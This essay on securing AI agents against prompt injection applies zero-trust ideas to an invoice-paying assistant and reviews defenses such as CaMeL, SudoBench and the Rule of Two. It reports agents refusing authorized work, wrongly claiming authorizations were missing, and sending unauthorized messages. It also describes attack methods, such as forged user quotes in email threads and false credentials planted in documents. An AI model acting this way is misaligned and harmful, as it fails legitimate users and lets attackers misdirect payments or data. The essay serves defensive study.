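Labels can make approval requests rarer and more informative. Suppose the company receives 200 invoices a month and two of them contain a changed account number. Requiring approval for any untrusted input would produce 200 requests, while requiring it only when the account differs from the register would produce two. Each of those two could show the old number, the new number and the email the new number came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points to research that also reduces requests by giving the planner access to the labels, so that it can choose steps that don't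 need approval.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that agents could offer to remember a user's choice. The stored approval has to be narrow, because one for "payments to this supplier" would also cover a payment next month to the supplier's supposed new account.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that expecting ordinary users to think about them makes him "deeply nervous". Each new tool needs its own rules about which inputs must be trusted. CaMeL also needs a full description of what the tool returns, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results. Qu and colleagues consider this impractical for large collections of third-party tools.

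CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, helps somewhat by checking the agent's plan before CaMeL runs anything. A language model can translate a plain English rule, such as "nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval", into formal logic. A conventional program then examines every path through the plan. If one path breaks the rule, the program returns it as a counterexample and the planner revises the plan. The company finds the problem before running a long investigation that would have ended in a refusal. But the translation may not match what the person meant, so a plan can pass the check by satisfying the wrong rule.

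Completion rates can overstate how much these protections reduce an agent's usefulness, since an unprotected agent gets credit for finishing jobs it should have refused. In *If Agents Were Angels*, enforcing policy outside the model reduced the share of requested jobs completed from 79.1 to 60.9 percent across four models. Many of the jobs completed without enforcement involved unsafe actions. When only safe and useful work counted, enforcement produced a gain of 21.8 percentage points.

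## Which lessons of zero trust hold for language models

Several authors already recommend zero trust for AI agents. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025), a survey of systems in which several models work together, lists prompt injection among the attacks that zero trust addresses but perimeter security doesn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the role of zero trust more narrowly: "Zero trust decides whether a subject may reach a resource." The invoice assistant may be allowed to reach both the mailbox and the payment service and still pay a thief. How much zero trust would help depends on how closely language models resemble networks.

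### The argument from analogy

The argument for carrying the lesson over has four steps:

1. A slot, like a network address, is evidence of a text's origin only while outsiders can't write to it or imitate it.
2. Outsiders can do both.
3. A slot alone should therefore not authorize a consequential action, such as a payment.
4. The remedy is a check on each action by a component that the requester can't influence.

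The conclusion about slots follows if consequential actions require reliable evidence of who is asking. The remedy is a separate claim about design, and it could be wrong even if the preceding argument is right.

Addresses and slots are both only as reliable as the controls on who can use them, but outsiders imitate them differently. A forged address fails unless it exactly matches an entry on the server's list. Text that imitates the user's style doesn't have to be exact, and a slightly better imitation may succeed slightly more often, so an attacker can keep improving it.

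Anyone who can send an email can write to the tool slot, and an outsider may be able to gain the user's authority from there. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested this on an email assistant whose user had authorized it only to read. A second model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message, and revised them after each failure. The attack succeeded in 96.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.67 percent for unrevised emails. Most often, the attacking model forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email thread. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the original email as an injection but mistook the forged quote for the user's instruction. Without further revision, the same emails worked 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4.

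False data can pass for trusted data in a similar way. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports serious flaws of this kind in six agents, including Claude in Chrome and Codex. The flaws let attackers choose where the web agents clicked and run their own code through the coding agents.

### Admission is not authorization

Some agent software still works like a perimeter firewall. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) traced what four related open-source harnesses do with a sender's identity and found that all four use it mainly to decide whether a message may reach the agent. The model then receives each instruction as plain text, without a list of what the user may do. One harness, IronClaw, keeps a stable identifier for each user but drops it before the text reaches the model. OpenClaw's security policy assumes a single trusted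 operator, which is reasonable for a personal assistant as long as it doesn't read other people's documents.

Even when a slot correctly identifies a message's author, the action the message requests may not be allowed. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorized it and for what purpose. For example, an employee might be authorized to order a payment to a supplier but not a bonus, though both orders arrive in the user slot.

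The slot a message arrives in can still serve as some evidence, as network location does in zero trust. A harness can refuse any payment order that first appears in a tool result, unless someone has delegated authority to that result. But it shouldn't approve a payment only because the order came in a user message.

### What a check outside the model can fix

Siu and colleagues also tested the proposed remedy. Each of their 135 scenarios comes in two versions that differ in one fact. In one scenario, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The harness has verified the memo's author as a colleague in the first version, but the author is an unverified outsider in the second. The agent should send the list only in the first version. It passes a scenario only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

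| What ten models received, on average | Both versions right (percent) | Acted in both | Acted in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authorization | 5.8 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| The source of each tool result | 20.1 | 43.0 | 34.3 |
| A list of permitted actions | 45.9 | 15.1 | 37.4 |
| Both the source and the list | 49.3 | 13.6 | 36.2 |
| Both, and a perfect check that blocks unauthorized calls | 62.9 | 0 | 37.1 |

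The 5.8 percent in the top row is due to chance, because the model can't tell the two versions apart without the extra information. Adding the source and the list raised the share of unauthorized requests the models refused from 40 to 86 percent, and adding the check raised it to 100. But the models completed only 61 to 63 percent of authorized requests in every condition. The check couldn't raise that share, because a harness can only block tool calls, not supply ones the model never made.

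In 22 percent of the failures on authorized requests, the model refused because the data was sensitive, and in 12 percent it claimed that an authorization was missing when the harness had not reported one missing. Some other failures came from the test's five-turn limit, but even with those excluded, completion with both kinds of information rises only to 66.7 percent. The remedy is therefore sound for preventing harm but incomplete. Zero trust assumes that an employee with permission to open a file can usually open it, whereas these models often failed to complete requests that were authorized.

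The perfect check was also hypothetical. In two thirds of the scenarios, a harness could perform it by comparing the call with the list of permitted actions. In the rest, the harness would have to determine which text had caused the call, which requires provenance tracking like CaMeL's.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a system in which the model suggests an action and fixed code decides whether to carry it out. The code requires authorization for the choice of action, its actual effect and the particular occasion. For an invoice, someone would have to authorize the decision to pay, the account that receives the money and that specific payment, so an earlier approval couldn't cover a second transfer.

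### Objections to the analogy

In a network, separate components make the request and interpret the policy, but a language model often does both. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) concludes that agent frameworks let the model, "the least trustworthy component in the system", control authority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, observes that traditional access control relies on an authenticated program following fixed business logic, which an agent doesn't do.

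This is a good objection to current designs, but a harness can separate the two jobs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents an email thread that mixed an authorized internal task with an unauthorized message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of cases. An explicit rule that outside messages needed approval reduced this to 12 percent. Ordinary code that enforced the same rule would have blocked all of those messages. But code can't apply a rule such as "pay only reasonable expenses". If a second model applies it, the attacker's text may influence that model too.

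Another objection is that natural language carries no credential. A program can present a certificate, but a sentence that begins "the finance director has approved" looks the same whoever wrote it. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) tries to address this by signing each segment of the context. In tests on two models, it cut successful injections from 86.7 percent to zero. But it relied only on instructions telling the models to respect the signed boundaries, and the tests covered a narrow range of attacks.

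Siu and colleagues tested forged credentials by putting false source labels and permissions inside documents. The system message told the models to accept only the harness's labels, but models still followed the forgeries in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, though with 30 runs each, their true rate could be as high as about 10 percent. Verifying credentials in the harness and using the result there is safer, because a payment then doesn't depend on how the model reads a label.

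A verified source can also send something harmful. Siu et al. included memos from verified colleagues that asked for actions the user's session didn't permit. A lookup would block all of these, because permission doesn't depend on origin. It would not help when the action is permitted but the content is false, as when a thief writes from a supplier's own mailbox. Zero trust has the same gap in networks, where it never checked whether an authorized person's data was true.

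The hardest objection to answer is that useful work requires outside text to change what the agent does. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an emailed refund request that says the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores the claim fails the honest employee, and one that believes it can be fooled. Suppose that an honest case and a fraudulent one give the agent exactly the same evidence, and that it acts with probability p. Then

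share of attacks carried out + share of honest requests blocked = p + (1 − p) = 1.

If the agent acts 10 percent of the time, it blocks 90 percent of the honest requests and carries out 10 percent of the dishonest ones. Training cannot lower both numbers, because the agent has no way to tell the two kinds of request apart.

New evidence can help an agent distinguish a real request from a forged one that looks the same. The proof doesn't show that every agent will face pairs it can't tell apart, because that depends on what the agent can verify. A record in the approvals system would distinguish the real refund from the forged one, and a call to the supplier would do the same for the invoice. This supports the zero trust practice of gathering evidence from outside the request. It also means that an agent with no way to verify a claim has to give up either some safety or some usefulness.

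Finally, zero trust still depends on trust, but moves it to components such as the policy engine and the identity provider. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' weaknesses, lists what must remain trustworthy in an agent system: the model's weights and system prompt, the software that runs its tools, the credential store, and the index of the company's own documents. It also recommends that designers treat the model's output as untrusted code. Moving trust is still worthwhile if it ends up in something people can inspect. A reviewer can read a short payment rule and test its limits, but nobody can do that with billions of weights.

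### Two rival analogies

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and many security engineers still find that comparison more natural than one with networks. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the problem as an "old bug class, new surface". The SQL comparison explains the cause well but is misleading about the fix, because no equivalent of the parameterized query works inside a model.

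David C prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and advises designers to limit the damage a confused model can do and to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not suit a language model. David C still finds a useful warning in the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to use SQL, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

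The other rival analogy compares models with people. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* imagines a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A worker refuses without consulting a policy, because people judge requests by what they see, who is asking and what is normal in the job. They also have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop when something feels wrong. The essay finds models far more gullible than people, and proposes a trilemma in which an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. A drive-through needs speed and security, so its agent should be able only to take food orders and pass everything else to a manager.

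Some evidence supports this comparison. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents judged an unusual request better after seeing a few normal ones from the same person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 percent of out-of-scope requests without such a history and 7.0 percent with one. However, an attacker could try to shape that history.

People are less reliable than the drive-through example suggests. The essay also mentions a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and were asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused, and the rate fell to about 5 percent among those who had already seen 50 or more approval prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of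 the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and people may take more care with their own projects. Still, the interruption reflex seems to weaken with repeated use.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) draws a more practical lesson from the human comparison. A company expects customers to deceive some of its support staff, so its software caps the refunds staff can give. OpenAI recommends building the controls a human would face in the agent's position. Like zero trust, this approach enforces limits outside the requester. The two analogies explain the problem differently but have similar implications for a payment tool.

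### Planning for a model that has failed

In a network, "assume breach" means planning for an intruder on a nearby machine, and the equivalent for an agent is planning for a model that already follows an attacker's instructions or treats the attacker's claims as true. Two simple rules apply this idea to choosing an agent's tools.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An assistant that can read the payroll, receive strangers' emails and send its own has all three, so one malicious email could make it send out the payroll. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. Willison later, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers external communication the easiest to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this for ChatGPT by limiting outbound network requests,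 which does not prevent injections but makes it harder to get data out.

Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. The invoice fraud can succeed without a data leak. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of these things within one session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and be able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. The invoice assistant has all three, so the company would have to remove one.

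| Property to remove | Change to the invoice assistant | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads email only from approved suppliers | A thief may control a supplier's mailbox |
| Sensitive access | It works on a test copy of the payment system | It can't pay anyone |
| Changes and outside communication | It drafts payments for an employee to approve | The employee may approve without checking |

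Willison calls the rule the best practical advice available but objects to one part of it. Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe, but *New prompt injection papers* now notes that this pair can do harm even without private data. An agent that browses the web and posts to a public forum could spread an attacker's links. An exception would make the rule more accurate but reduce its simplicity, which is much of its value.

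Meta concedes that human approval works poorly for background work. It also allows an agent to change properties during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Because the limit applies to each session, a company also has to keep saved notes from carrying an attacker's text into the next session.

Both rules are coarser than zero trust. They restrict which tools an agent may combine, while a policy engine could allow one payment and refuse the next. Meta therefore presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

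### Gaps, exceptions and upkeep

Most zero trust strategies covered half or less of an organization's systems, and policies for agents will probably leave similar gaps. A company might put a check on its payment tool but forget that the assistant can also open the bank's website in a browser and make payments there without passing the check.

Claude Code users are already granting themselves exceptions that resemble the waivers and workarounds that weakened zero trust in offices. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules, such as one for every Python command, allowed almost anything in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with the classifier,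 partly counters this by ignoring the broadest rules while it is on.

Vendors make exceptions too. Anthropic once let a Claude tool open links it found on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how a researcher used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

Upkeep grows with the number of tools. OpenAI advises companies to review tools in combination as well as alone, because a tool that reads sensitive data is more dangerous when combined with one that sends messages. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so doubling the tools roughly quadruples the pairs to review. OpenAI also warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push users toward alternatives with less oversight. Results from Siu and colleagues suggest this push will be strong, since their models failed more than a third of authorized requests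 even before any check blocked them.

### Three positions on where to put the defense

Supporters of better training want models that reliably recognize whom to obey. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI considers guarantees difficult but expects to reduce the risk substantially by continually finding and countering attacks. The goal is an agent that users can trust like a security-aware colleague. Training is also the only one of these approaches that can get a model to complete more of the requests it should accept.

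A recent test commissioned by Anthropic gave encouraging results. It covered 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average without extra safeguards. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83 percent of the time even with an automatic reviewer, so in this test good training protected more than an added safeguard. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and their designers had optimized them against an older Claude model.

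Training a model to resist injection can also make some failures more common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained this way. When the user had authorized only reading and an email claimed that the model was allowed to do more, SecAlign sent an unauthorized reply 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent for the original model. On a separate set of injections, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6 percent of them, while the original model warned about 89.8 percent.

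Those who favor enforcement outside the model argue that attackers are persistent. Willison considers 99 percent protection a failing grade in application security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 percent. David C likewise wants conventional safeguards that constrain what the system can do. CaMeL and FIDES follow this approach, and their rules hold however persuasive the injected text is. However, they leave some tasks unfinished, require someone to maintain policies, and don't protect against a false claim in a field that outsiders are allowed to fill.

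A third group combines the two. OpenAI writes that its safety training stops most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT. For the rest, software detects when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and asks the user or blocks the transmission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also favor combining a model that reasons about whether a request is appropriate with a system that verifies the claims behind it.

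Layering defenses helps less when the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose 1 percent of attacks get past the model's training and a second check misses 7 percent. If the failures are independent, 0.07 percent of attacks succeed. If every attack that gets past the model also gets past the check, 1 percent still succeed. Two language models that read the same text are more likely to share a weakness than a model and a fixed payment rule.

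In Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, announced on August 7, 2026, none of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models. Later that month, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that worked 80 percent of the time by Rehberger's count. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.
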